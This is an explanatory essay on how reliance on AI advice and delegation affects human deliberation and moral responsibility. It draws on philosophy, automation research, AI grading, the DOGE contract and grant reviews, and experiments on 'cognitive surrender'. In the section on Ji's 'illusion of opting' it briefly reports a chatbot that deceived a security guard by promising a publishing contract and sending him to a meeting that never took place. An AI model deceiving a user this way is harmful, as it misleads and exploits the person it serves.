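# How AI Systems Displace Human Deliberation, and What This Does to Moral Agency

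## What deliberation and moral agency are

Deliberation is the weighing of reasons for and against possible actions in order to decide what to do. Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility for what one does. Philosophers have long connected the two. Adults answer for their conduct in a way that small children do not, and one plausible reason is that adults can stop and think about what they ought to do. People now ask artificial intelligence (AI) systems what to do, read summaries in which software has already sorted the considerations, and hand over whole tasks along with the choices they involve. Whether this harms moral agency depends on how much deliberation contributes to it, and philosophers and psychologists disagree sharply about that.

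### The steps of a decision

Suppose a nurse finds at the end of a shift that a colleague gave a patient twice the prescribed dose of a painkiller and left it off the chart. The patient is fine. Should the nurse report it?

Before weighing anything, the nurse has to *notice* that something matters. Many people would take the same mismatch between the chart and the drug cupboard for sloppy paperwork. The nurse then *frames* the situation as a question of patient safety or of loyalty to a tired friend. Someone who sees a question of loyalty will *find options* such as having a quiet word or staying silent, while someone who sees a question of safety will think of filing a report or checking whether the labels on the ward are confusing. Next, the nurse *weighs reasons*. A similar error might harm the next patient, the colleague might lose their job, and staff can't learn from an error that nobody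 reports. The nurse *decides* and then *acts*, which is a separate step because people can decide to have an awkward conversation and then not have it. Afterwards, the nurse *reviews* how things turned out and *answers* for the decision if the colleague or the ward manager asks about it.

Real decisions are less orderly than this. People discover a new option while weighing the others, or reframe the question the next day. Strictly speaking, only the weighing is deliberation, but the earlier steps determine what there is to weigh. A person can therefore do all the weighing and still leave much of the decision to whoever framed it.

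Generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other content on request, can enter at nearly all of these steps. A chatbot that the nurse consults may describe the problem as one of safety or of loyalty, list options, compare the reasons, recommend one course and later draft the explanation for the manager. The nurse still decides whether to send the report. Agentic AI, or an AI agent, can also take a series of actions towards a goal, such as sending messages or buying things, with little step-by-step instruction. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes an agent asked to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, it might check showtimes and reviews, consult what it has learned of the person's tastes, and pay. An agent that reconciled a hospital's drug records could likewise spot the missing dose and file a report before the nurse had looked at the chart,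 so the nurse would never reach even the first step.

The word "agent" can mislead because moral agency requires much more than agency in general. Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree along seven dimensions, including representing the environment, having goals, planning, learning and working without outside control. They grant a little of it to a robot vacuum cleaner.

### Control, knowledge and responsiveness to reasons

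Philosophers usually name two conditions for being responsible for an act, knowledge and control. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a wall button, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems directly to blame only if he knew what he was doing, realised it was wrong (or at least that it would hurt someone), had some idea of the consequences and believed he could have done something else. Philosophers dispute the details, and some deny that responsibility requires awareness at all.

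If John mistook the button for a light switch, he has an excuse, unless his ignorance was his own fault. It would be his fault if, for example, he had thrown away the instruction booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. The philosopher Holly Smith calls an earlier failure that leads to such ignorance a "benighting act". A nurse who signs off a chart after reading only an AI summary of it may have committed one. Some philosophers, following Michael Zimmerman, ask whether John understood what he was risking when he threw the booklet away. If he did not, they excuse him again, and by the same reasoning they would excuse a great deal of ordinary carelessness.

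Philosophers also disagree about whether the relevant beliefs must be consciously in mind at the moment of acting. If they must, a babysitter who forgets a child's allergy and serves the wrong food has an excuse, and people could escape blame by not thinking about what they are doing. That seems far too lenient, so other philosophers also count beliefs that a person holds without attending to them. If they are right, someone who leaves the thinking to a machine can still be to blame.

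Control is harder to define. In 1969, Harry Frankfurt offered a famous counterexample to the obvious proposal that people control an act only if they could have done otherwise. Jones is considering some action. Black wants him to do it and is ready to interfere with his thinking if he wavers, but Jones does it on his own and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible.

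John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built the most influential theory of control on cases like this, according to *Moral Responsibility*, another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They look at the process that actually produced the act and ask what it would have done if there had been good reason to act differently. A hypnotised person would have done the same thing whatever the reasons, and so is not responsible. Jones's ordinary thinking could have responded to a reason to stop, even though Black would then have stepped in. Fischer and Ravizza add that the process must be the person's own. It need not respond to every good reason, but its responses must form an understandable pattern, so that someone who accepts one reason as sufficient also accepts a stronger one. Some of the reasons must be moral ones. They call control that meets these conditions "guidance control".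 The test does not require conscious deliberation, so a well-formed habit might pass it.

### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Suppose the nurse says nothing about the missing dose. A friend who hears of it may think the nurse timid. The manager may ask, "Why did you keep quiet instead of telling me?" And the patient may be angry that nobody seemed to care. Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argues that reactions like these involve three different conceptions of responsibility. Shoemaker later developed the idea in a book, which Talbert reviews in *Responsibility from the Margins* (2016). The friend is judging character and treats the silence as *attributable* to the nurse. The manager is examining the nurse's judgement and treats the nurse as *answerable*, meaning someone who can properly be asked for their reasons. The patient is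 responding to a lack of regard and holds the nurse *accountable*.

On Shoemaker's view, a person can be responsible in one of these senses but not the others. A psychopath's cruelty may deserve disdain because it reflects his character, even though he cannot see other people's interests as reasons and so is neither answerable nor accountable for ignoring them. The manager's question shows why answerability demands the most of judgement. To answer it, the nurse has to make a comparison, which is possible only by seeing what counted in favour of speaking up.

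In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker that reuses his title, Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. What Shoemaker calls accountability is, for Smith, answerability in cases where someone has broken an obligation to others. On her view, to be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. The person need not have thought about the reasons beforehand, or even remember them, as long as they took something as a reason and others can reasonably expect them to defend it. This matters for AI advice because a nurse who follows a chatbot's recommendation can later repeat the chatbot's reasons to a manager without having acted for those reasons.

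### Why deliberation seemed to matter, and the case against it

The idea that deliberation makes conduct properly one's own has roots in Aristotle and Kant. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle holds that people deliberate about what is in their power, and more about how to reach an end than about the end itself. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. People reason back from a goal to something they can do now, and choice is the resulting desire to do it. Aristotle thinks children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose in this sense. *Rethinking personhood and agency* (Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo, 2026) notes that later thinkers drew on his notion of *praxis*, reasoned action towards meaningful ends, to develop modern ideas of free will and autonomy.

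Kant considered the capacity to give oneself moral laws through reason central to being a person. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, he defined immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without another's guidance. Some reliance on AI advice would fit that description.

Even Aristotle thought that people can act well without deliberating. He observed that courage in a sudden alarm reveals more about character than courage in a foreseen danger, because there is no time to calculate. A good deal of recent philosophy and psychology takes this observation much further.

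Part of the case is purely logical. People start and stop deliberating for reasons. The nurse starts because the matter is serious and stops because it is late. If acting for a reason always required deliberating first, the nurse would have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on without end. So people must sometimes be able to respond to reasons without deliberating first.

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, argues that such direct responses can deserve full moral credit. On this account, people deserve praise for a right act when they do it for the reasons that make it right. Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices only because a good name is profitable, fails this test. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery when he deliberates and concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, since everyone he knows regards helping a slave escape as theft. But when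 the chance comes, he cannot do it. Arpaly thinks Huck holds back because he has come to see Jim as a person, without ever reflecting on it, so on her account he acts for the right reason and deserves credit, even though he believes he is doing wrong. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, disagrees, arguing that a morally worthy act has to come from knowing that it is right, and Huck lacks that knowledge. But a person can know that an act is right without weighing anything at the time, so Sliwa's view does not require deliberation either.

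The psychologist Jonathan Haidt raises another objection. He holds that feeling usually settles a moral judgement and that people mostly reason afterwards to defend it. Minozzi and Neblo (2025), who criticise the theory, summarise him as claiming that reason evolved as a tool of rhetoric and still works that way in modern ethics and politics. His best-known evidence comes from a story about an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once, using several forms of birth control. People condemn the pair, struggle to say why, and go on condemning them, which Haidt calls "moral dumbfounding". If he is right, an AI that takes over someone's deliberation has mostly taken over the task of justifying judgements the person has already made.

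Peter Railton has a higher opinion of intuitions, which makes the challenge to deliberation harder to dismiss. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) draws on neuroscience to describe the emotional system behind intuition as a flexible learning system that keeps updating its picture of what is good or bad in a situation. On Railton's reading of Haidt's story, as Greene (2017) recounts it in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, the siblings were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, and people who condemn them may be sensing a real risk that they cannot put into words.

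### What deliberation still does

Much of this is true. People often act well without deliberating, and sometimes better than if they had. But deliberation before or after those acts can still be important, most clearly when people need to correct what they do.

Greene agrees with Railton that trained intuitions can be smart, but adds that the training must cover a representative range of cases and give feedback that matches the person's own values. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may manage in the Mediterranean but not know how to ice fish in Manitoba. In an unfamiliar setting, it may be better to start from an explicit goal and work out which action would serve it. Greene expects the feedback to go wrong in public moral controversies, because each group's training may simply reinforce its own side's views.

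Huck grew up with that kind of training, and Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, follows him past the scene that Arpaly discusses. After failing to turn Jim in, Huck resolves to stop bothering about right and wrong and do whatever comes handiest. He later goes along with Tom Sawyer in keeping Jim locked up for weeks as a game, with rats in the cabin and a piece of metal hidden in his food. Huck never asks whether slavery is wrong, although abolitionists were active across the river. Clarke also doubts that anyone can tell why Huck didn't turn Jim in. He may have seen Jim as a person, or he may only have felt that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than other slaves, and both explanations fit what he did.

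A novel is weak evidence about how minds work, and deliberation did not serve Huck well when he tried it. In both of his major struggles with his conscience, he goes on believing that it is wrong to help Jim escape, and helps him anyway. Clarke accepts that more thinking would not have guaranteed a better answer. Clarke's modest claim that it would have made one possible is hard to deny.

The evidence that deliberation *trains* intuitions is weaker. Railton's example is a defence lawyer who senses that she is losing the jury and drops her detached style. Greene attributes her success to a long exchange between conscious reasoning and gut feeling. But the lawyer is fictional, and the research that Railton and Greene cite concerns learning from experience and feedback in general, with no special role for conscious deliberation. The most likely link is the review step, when a nurse who made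 the decision sees the result and can learn from it.

Deliberation also prepares people to justify themselves. On Smith's view, people can be answerable for an act they did not think about beforehand, but they are still expected to offer a defence if asked, and the people in Haidt's study could not offer one. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect*, a reply to Railton, makes a similar point against philosophers, arguing that even if intuitions come from sophisticated learning, anyone who relies on them in an argument must give some reason to trust them. The same applies to a ward manager who decides what to do about a dosing error because one option feels right.

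### What the worry about AI has to claim

The worry about AI must therefore be that relying on it weakens people's own responsiveness to moral reasons, whether they exercise it by deliberating or by feeling. A decline in deliberation is not enough by itself to justify the worry, since people skip deliberation all the time, often without loss.

Even Arpaly's account, which gives deliberation a small role, supports this version of the worry. Arpaly compares two people who give the same amount to charity, one out of compassion and the other purely because an accountant urged it. The gifts do equal good, but the compassionate giver deserves more praise. Someone who reports a colleague only because a chatbot recommended it resembles the second giver. Fischer and Ravizza's test supports a similar conclusion, though less directly. If the moral reasons had been different, a good AI might have given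 different advice, and the person would then have acted differently, so the person and the AI together are somewhat responsive to reasons. But it is doubtful that the AI's part counts as the person's own process.

Whether an AI system displaces deliberation in a particular case also depends on what the person would have done without it. If the nurse would have kept quiet out of habit, a chatbot that mentions the next patient's safety gives the nurse another reason to consider and displaces no deliberation. The loss is most likely when the situation is unfamiliar, when the person's upbringing or workplace has trained the wrong reactions, or when someone will later be owed an explanation. The longer-term claim is that people who rarely decide for themselves become worse at it. That claim depends on evidence about practice and skill, which a definition of moral agency cannot supply.

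## How assisting a judgement differs from replacing it

Almost every aid replaces some mental work. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, give the example of a calculator, which arguably does not improve a person's mathematical ability, since it does the multiplication for them. But someone working out whether they can afford to take in an elderly parent loses little by leaving the sums to a machine. The calculator replaces their arithmetic but assists their decision. So asking whether an aid replaces thinking is useful only if we specify which parts of a decision the person must keep.

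### Levels of automation

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before chatbots. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-point scale of automation. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. Further up, it offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. Around the middle, it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and one step higher, it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At the top, it decides and acts without regard to the person.

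A single scale doesn't show what kind of work the computer is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. A hospital system might collect every drug record automatically, highlight mismatches, and leave the nurse to choose what to do. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide which functions to automate and how far, and they warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a nurse who used to check charts now watches for alerts.

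The model fits generative AI less well. A chatbot user can change the division of labour with each prompt, whereas the designer of a control room fixes it in advance. And in a moral decision, gathering and analysing information already involve a good deal of judgement. An AI summary of a quarrel between two employees counts as "analysis", but it may have partly settled who was at fault.

### Judgement and epistemic control

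Mühlhoff (2026), in *From delegation to moral abdication*, examines users' prompts and the workflows around them, because classifying AI only by sector, task or abstract risk category tells us little about how a particular person uses it. He asks how much judgement the user delegates to the language model and how much epistemic control the user keeps over the knowledge that the model draws on.

Delegating judgement means letting the model decide which considerations matter, how much they matter or what conclusion follows from them. Epistemic control means having a firm grasp of the underlying facts. An official who pastes in a contract they have read and asks a question about it knows what the answer should be based on and can check it. If the official asks whether the price is fair, the answer may be based on whatever the model learned in training, which the official cannot inspect.

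Mühlhoff calls prompts "delegation artifacts" because they show how a user has divided the thinking, including the value judgements, between themselves and the system. A reader can see which terms the user defined and which they left to the model. This helps to distinguish uses that look alike on the screen. Some may be cognitive offloading, which means using an outside aid for part of a mental task while keeping control of the whole. Others may be closer to what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

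His main ethical claim is that language models can be defensibly used only as tools. Users must keep epistemic control, judge independently, and be able to justify the decision and take responsibility for it. Without these conditions, delegation risks becoming *moral abdication*. The term fits an official who signs a cancellation letter without ever examining the grounds for it, because they still hold the office but no longer exercise the judgement it requires.

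This standard may be too strict. Doctors rely on laboratory tests they could not perform, and a minister relies on auditors whose figures nobody in the ministry could reproduce. Neither has much control over the underlying knowledge. But the laboratory and the auditors can answer for their part of the work. When an official relies on a language model, there may be nobody else to ask, so the official's own grasp of the reasons matters more. This argument for the standard works for cancelling contracts and grading students, but it is much less persuasive for choosing a restaurant, where nobody is owed a justification.

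### One contract, seven requests

Suppose an official is responsible for a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that hospital staff use to reposition patients. The official pastes the contract into a chatbot and types one of the requests below, which are sorted roughly by Mühlhoff's two questions.

| Request | Judgement delegated | Epistemic control kept |
|---|---|---|
| "Quote the clauses that say what the contractor must do." | Very little | High, since the official can compare each quotation with the contract |
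| "Summarise this contract." | Some, since the model selects what is important | High if the official knows the contract, much lower if they read only the summary |
| "What do contracts like this usually cost?" | Little | Low, since the answer comes from outside the contract |
| "Does this contract directly support patient care?" | A good deal, since the model has to interpret "directly" | Moderate, since the contract is at hand but the model's interpretation may not be |
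| "List the main reasons for and against cancelling it." | A good deal, though the official still weighs the reasons | Moderate, since some reasons will come from outside the contract |
| "Recommend whether to cancel it." | Most of it, though the official can refuse | Low unless the official checks the grounds |
| "Decide whether to cancel it." | All of it | Low |

How much judgement an official delegates can vary independently of how much control they keep over the facts. An official who asks a model about typical costs delegates little judgement but has no idea where the figure came from. An official could also attach the full contract and the maintenance records, tell the model to use nothing else, and then ask for a decision. This keeps good control of the facts but leaves the judgement to the model.

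Whether a request assists a judgement or replaces it depends on the user's situation as well as the wording. Someone who negotiated a contract delegates very little by asking for a summary of it, while someone with ninety others to read that morning delegates far more with the same request.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, also considers repetition. It rates delegation as moderate when a user keeps asking "what should I do" and the AI keeps recommending specific actions without helping the user think the choice through. Its guideline is three or more instances in a conversation, which makes sense because a user who asks for one recommendation may only want a second opinion. The scheme also covers writing that expresses personal values, such as a private message or a dating profile, when the AI produces it with little input from the user.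 A user who types "Write an apology to my sister" isn't asking the AI for a decision, but somebody has to decide what the apology is for. Nobody knows how common such delegation is. According to *The social consequences of AI delegation*, the evidence that people use language models in place of their own deliberation is uneven.

### Automated grading

Mühlhoff, who uses automated grading in education as one of his two case studies, argues that interfaces and institutional framing can hide how much judgement a user delegates. For example, a teacher who clicks a button marked "grade" never sees the prompt behind it, and so cannot tell who decided how many marks to give for a correct method when the final answer is wrong.

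Designs for AI grading differ a great deal. *Beyond human subjectivity and error* (2024) describes one in which people grade as usual while an AI grades in parallel. If the two scores for a question are far apart, the software sends the question to another person, perhaps a more senior academic. This delegates little judgement to the AI, because one person has already marked the work and another resolves any large difference in the scores.

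In another design from *Beyond human subjectivity and error*, the grader enters a score, say five out of ten, and the AI then writes an explanation of what the student got right and what was missing. The grader can use, change or discard it. The automation looks modest because the grader still decides the score, but they no longer fully answer for it. The student receives reasons that a model wrote to fit the number. If the student asks why they lost five marks, the grader may repeat an explanation that had nothing to do with how the score was chosen.

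A grader delegates more, at least provisionally, when the AI proposes both the score and the feedback. *PyEvalAI* (2025) describes such a system for programming notebooks in a numerical mathematics course, where human tutors checked the AI's work on 277 solutions. They left both score and feedback unchanged in 57.8% of cases, changed both in 25.6%, and changed only one in the rest. Altogether they changed the score about a third of the time, so they were not approving the AI's work automatically.

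These tutors were checking the AI to measure its accuracy, though, and a tutor with a stack of notebooks and a deadline might check less. The 57.8% may also include cases in which a tutor would have given a slightly different mark alone but found the AI's acceptable. Numerical mathematics is also relatively easy to check, because a tutor can often establish whether the code works. With an essay, the AI's mark depends on what it treats as originality or insight, and a tutor has to redo most of the grading to check that.

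### Contract termination

Mühlhoff's other case study is contract termination in public administration. One unusually well-documented example of such delegation is a 2025 review at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). Sahil Lavingia, the software engineer who programmed it, published his prompts, and the news outlet ProPublica analysed them with outside experts. Lavingia was working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting body. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA has about 76,000.

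Lavingia's program gave a language model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or roughly 2,500 words. In the first pass, the model extracted facts such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel.

The first pass delegated almost no judgement, but the model still got facts badly wrong. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only thousands of dollars. Lavingia had no good reason to rely on the model for these figures, because accurate ones were available in public databases. He told ProPublica that VA staff later corrected the errors.

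The second pass left much of the judgement to the model. Lavingia told the model to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, but did not say what made a consultant "necessary" or which benefits were "core". The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable, which the procurement expert Waldo Jaquith said is hard even for a human. It flagged internet service for VA offices as munchable because the service was several steps removed from clinical care.

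Lavingia and his colleagues had added clarifications to the prompts after earlier runs. ProPublica found that the only ones responding to past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. People had therefore exercised some judgement about which mistakes were worth fixing, but they never corrected the model for flagging too many contracts.

Whether this amounted to moral abdication is harder to establish. The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen of them that the VA later cancelled. Lavingia said that he would never recommend simply following his code's output, and that no contract ended without human review. The VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, but many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who had made the final decisions. The prompts establish that much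 was delegated at the start, but not how much judgement the reviewers then exercised, or whether some of them approved the list without assessing it.

### Decisions hidden in rankings, summaries and defaults

Lavingia delivered his results with the "munchable" contracts at the top and the others below. Nobody had to follow that order, but with tens of thousands of contracts and a month to review them, it would largely determine which ones anybody read closely. A ranking can therefore determine what happens to items near the bottom without anyone considering them.

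*Summaries* can do the same. The ceiling lifts in the example above come from a real VA contract. The model labelled every field for that contract "not found" but still classified it as "munchable", on the assumption that it covered administrative or related support. The contract described the lifts as critical safety devices. A reviewer who saw only the model's justification would have had little reason to open the contract.

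The same output contained a *default*, which was to count a lack of evidence that the contract was essential as a reason to cancel it. An agency could just as well keep any contract it knows nothing about. Choosing between those two rules is a policy decision that affects patients, and here the choice appeared in a subordinate clause of the model's output.

Whether a system assists or replaces a judgement also depends on who decides what the terms mean. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a term has several legitimate readings and a language model settles on one. A hiring manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicants might mean the most experienced or the most promising. If the model ranks them by experience, the manager can interview the top five, argue with colleagues about them and choose freely among them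 without noticing that the ranking left out more promising applicants.

A request that appears to ask only for a classification can hand over a judgement. In 2025, two DOGE staffers fed descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts that the chatbot flagged a whaling museum that wanted to create an inclusive experience for visitors. DOGE adopted the outputs wholesale and terminated more than 1,400 grants. Because a "yes" meant cancellation, classifying a grant also decided whether it would continue.

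In May 2026 a federal court refused to let the government distance itself from ChatGPT's answers, because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion. Ascher takes the lesson to be that a language model is a tool however carelessly people use it, so the government must take responsibility for the results. Mühlhoff uses the word differently, treating tool use as a standard that users can fail to meet. The DOGE staffers evidently failed to meet it. Both views can be right, because people can be accountable for a decision they never properly made.

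*The decision no one authored* describes the general problem well. A person may have the power to override a system, be encouraged to use that power and remain answerable for the outcome, yet never judge the frame the decision depends on, because the system supplied it.

However, people inherit frames from many sources. A nurse fills in an incident form that someone else designed, and a teacher follows a marking scheme written by a committee. Inheriting a frame can't be enough to displace deliberation, or hardly anyone would ever have deliberated. But the committee argued over the marking scheme, and a teacher can read it and complain to them, whereas a model's working definition of "direct patient care" may have no author and may change from one contract to the next.

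### The illusion of opting

Framing may matter even more when people do not yet know what they want. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) adapts the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's idea of *opting*, which means confronting a choice that will change one's life and may be irreversible, aware of the life one is giving up. Selecting an *option* is much less demanding. Ullmann-Margalit contrasted opting with *converting*, in which a person is coerced into a new outlook, and with *drifting*, in which inertia or circumstance carries them into a new life. These terms describe how someone enters a new life, which may turn out well even if they drifted into it.

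Suppose a student asks an AI system what to study. It ranks several courses, estimates the chance of admission to each and explains why the top one is a good fit. The student takes it. Ji thinks the student may be drifting, despite appearing to opt, because the system has already described which futures are realistic or responsible. A longer list would not solve the problem. The estimates may even make it worse by presenting a deeply uncertain future as an ordinary forecast. A student can't learn from an 80% chance of admission to medical school what it will be like to have become a doctor.

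Ji's examples support this only in part. In one, a chatbot praised a Guangdong security guard's poems for months, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to a meeting that never took place. The chatbot deceived him, which is a more familiar wrong. In the other, a student chooses computer science because AI has made it look valuable, just as AI is transforming entry-level programming. The student may have been unlucky, and careful deliberation might not have helped. Neither example isolates the effect Ji describes, in which an AI arranges the options without deceiving anyone. Parents and careers advisers also arrange options, and Ji offers a conceptual argument but does not measure whether AI systems leave people less able to question the arrangement.

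The account suggests asking someone who has followed a ranked recommendation whether they can say what they gave up, and whether they could have challenged the terms in which the system presented the choice. A student who can answer yes to both has probably opted, even if they took the first course on the list.

Ji also objects that debates about human oversight focus on the professional who uses the AI and neglect the person the decision affects. In the VA review, for example, some contractors wrote to Lavingia after he posted his code to ask him why their contracts had been cut. He said he had not made those decisions, but his prompts were the closest thing to an explanation the contractors could find.

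### If the aid is part of the mind

This section has so far treated the person and the AI as separate, but in *The Extended Mind* (1998) the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a tool can be part of its user's mind. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, just as Inga, whose memory is fine, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. They point out that he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically, and that he also consciously endorsed its contents when he wrote them down.

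This suggests an objection to the distinction between assisting and replacing. If someone carries an AI assistant everywhere and it has information about their history and values, then perhaps when the assistant weighs reasons, the person is weighing them, with a larger mind than before, and nothing has displaced their deliberation. Erler and Müller acknowledge that the extended-mind thesis may challenge even the simple claim that a calculator leaves its user's abilities unchanged. The condition about trust strengthens the objection. Clark and Chalmers expect people to trust an aid automatically once it has become part of the mind, just as Inga trusts her memory without checking it. Accepting an AI's answer without checking it looks like the plainest case of replacement, but it is also consistent with the AI being part of the user's mind.

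One reply is that Otto wrote the notebook himself, so it holds conclusions he has already accepted, whereas an AI's advice to cancel a contract may be a conclusion its user never reached. Clark and Chalmers thought it debatable whether a person must have endorsed something earlier to believe it now, so a defender of the objection could drop that requirement. But then a false address that a stranger slipped into the notebook would become Otto's belief as soon as he was disposed to trust it, which is hard to accept.

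A better reply accepts that the assistant is part of the mind but denies that this settles anything about agency. A hypnotic suggestion operates entirely inside a person's head, yet it fails Fischer and Ravizza's test of control. So even if an AI assistant belongs to someone's extended mind, we still have to ask whether that person can notice its mistakes, correct them and justify its conclusions. These questions are close to Mühlhoff's conditions for tool use. Otto meets the conditions fairly well, since he can cross out an address that proves wrong, but someone whose AI provider replaces the underlying model overnight may not know that anything has changed.

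The objection does show that an aid is not a replacement merely because it is outside the body. A person with a failing memory might use an assistant to keep track of their promises and the priorities they recorded themselves. They may deliberate better with it, and taking it away would damage their agency.

The Cosmos Institute's *Authors vs. Characters* asks where this kind of extension might stop. Writing took over some of the work of memory, and maps took over some of the work of navigation. The old skills tended to decline, but people could turn to higher-level work, and the result has historically been worth the loss. Deliberation may be different, because people use it to decide what else to hand over. A driver who uses cruise control on the highway but not in city traffic is judging where the device can be trusted. People can rely on many aids and still make that judgement themselves.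 If they leave it to the aid as well, they have no independent way to tell when a task is beyond what the aid can handle.

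## Accepting an AI's answer without checking it

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested whether people judge for themselves when to trust a chatbot. They gave people short puzzles and access to a chatbot that, without their knowledge, was wrong about half the time. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong usually gave its answer as their own.

### A third system beside intuition and deliberation

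Many psychologists divide thinking into two kinds, which Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous as System 1 and System 2. System 1 is fast and intuitive. Nave gives the examples of adding two and two and recognising an angry face in an interview with The Capitol Forum (*Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"*, 2026). System 2 is slow and takes effort, as in multiplying 1,347 by 12. On the usual account, System 1 answers first, and System 2 steps in if something seems wrong or enough is at stake. Shaw and Nave call System 2 "deliberation", so their use of the word covers arithmetic as well as weighing reasons about what to do.

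Psychologists dispute how real the division is. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* treats it only as a heuristic, because an experienced doctor's fast judgement can be accurate pattern recognition learned through practice.

Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning done by software outside the brain. They argue that the older theories assume all thinking happens in the head, and so leave out how someone decides whether to trust, check or reject a machine's reasoning. Their theory describes several routes to an answer. In *cognitive offloading*, a person starts to reason, passes part of the problem to the AI, then uses the result to finish reasoning. In *cognitive surrender*, the person glances at the problem, asks the AI and adopts its answer with little or no checking. According to Nave in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially*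 (2026), people who surrender don't notice that they have handed over the decision. At the extreme, which Shaw and Nave call "autopilot", the person adopts the answer without engaging with the question at all. An AI can also start deliberation, for example when its answer is so surprising that the person stops to check it.

It is debatable whether any of this requires a third system, since a knowledgeable friend is also outside the brain and answers questions on request. Shaw replies in the Wharton Executive Education article that a human expert knows one field, is not always available and tends to show doubt, while a chatbot will answer at any hour on almost any subject and rarely sounds unsure. Those differences are real but seem to be ones of degree, and Shaw and Nave's experiments had no human adviser for comparison. Their results are interesting even if the theory is wrong.

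### The puzzle experiments

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists designed so that a wrong answer springs to mind. In the best-known puzzle from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people immediately think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball actually costs five cents and the bat $1.05. Anyone who checks can find the mistake with simple arithmetic.

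In Study 1, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles of this type in a laboratory. 121 people worked alone, and 238 had ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) on the same page, to use as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation in both cases.

People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who had access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was wrong. These figures include the nearly half of puzzles on which they didn't consult it. When they did consult it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

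Many of the people counted in that last number would have been wrong without the chatbot, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to give anyway. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points overall, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the puzzles where they didn't consult it, it must have lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. So out of every 100 times that people consulted a wrong chatbot, they gave its answer about 80 times, but it turned a right answer into a wrong one only about 27 times, net. In most of the other 53 or so cases, people would probably have made the same mistake by intuition, so the chatbot displaced little deliberation.

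Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Some increase was reasonable, because their average accuracy rose by about five points. But confidence did not detectably fall among people who happened to receive more wrong answers, so they do not seem to have noticed how often the chatbot was wrong.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

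Study 2 gave 485 people the same kind of puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each. Study 3, with 450 people, offered about half of them 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. In both studies, everyone could use the chatbot on every puzzle except one, chosen at random, which served as the comparison.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
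|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

The AI columns for Study 2 look more extreme than the others because they cover only people who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

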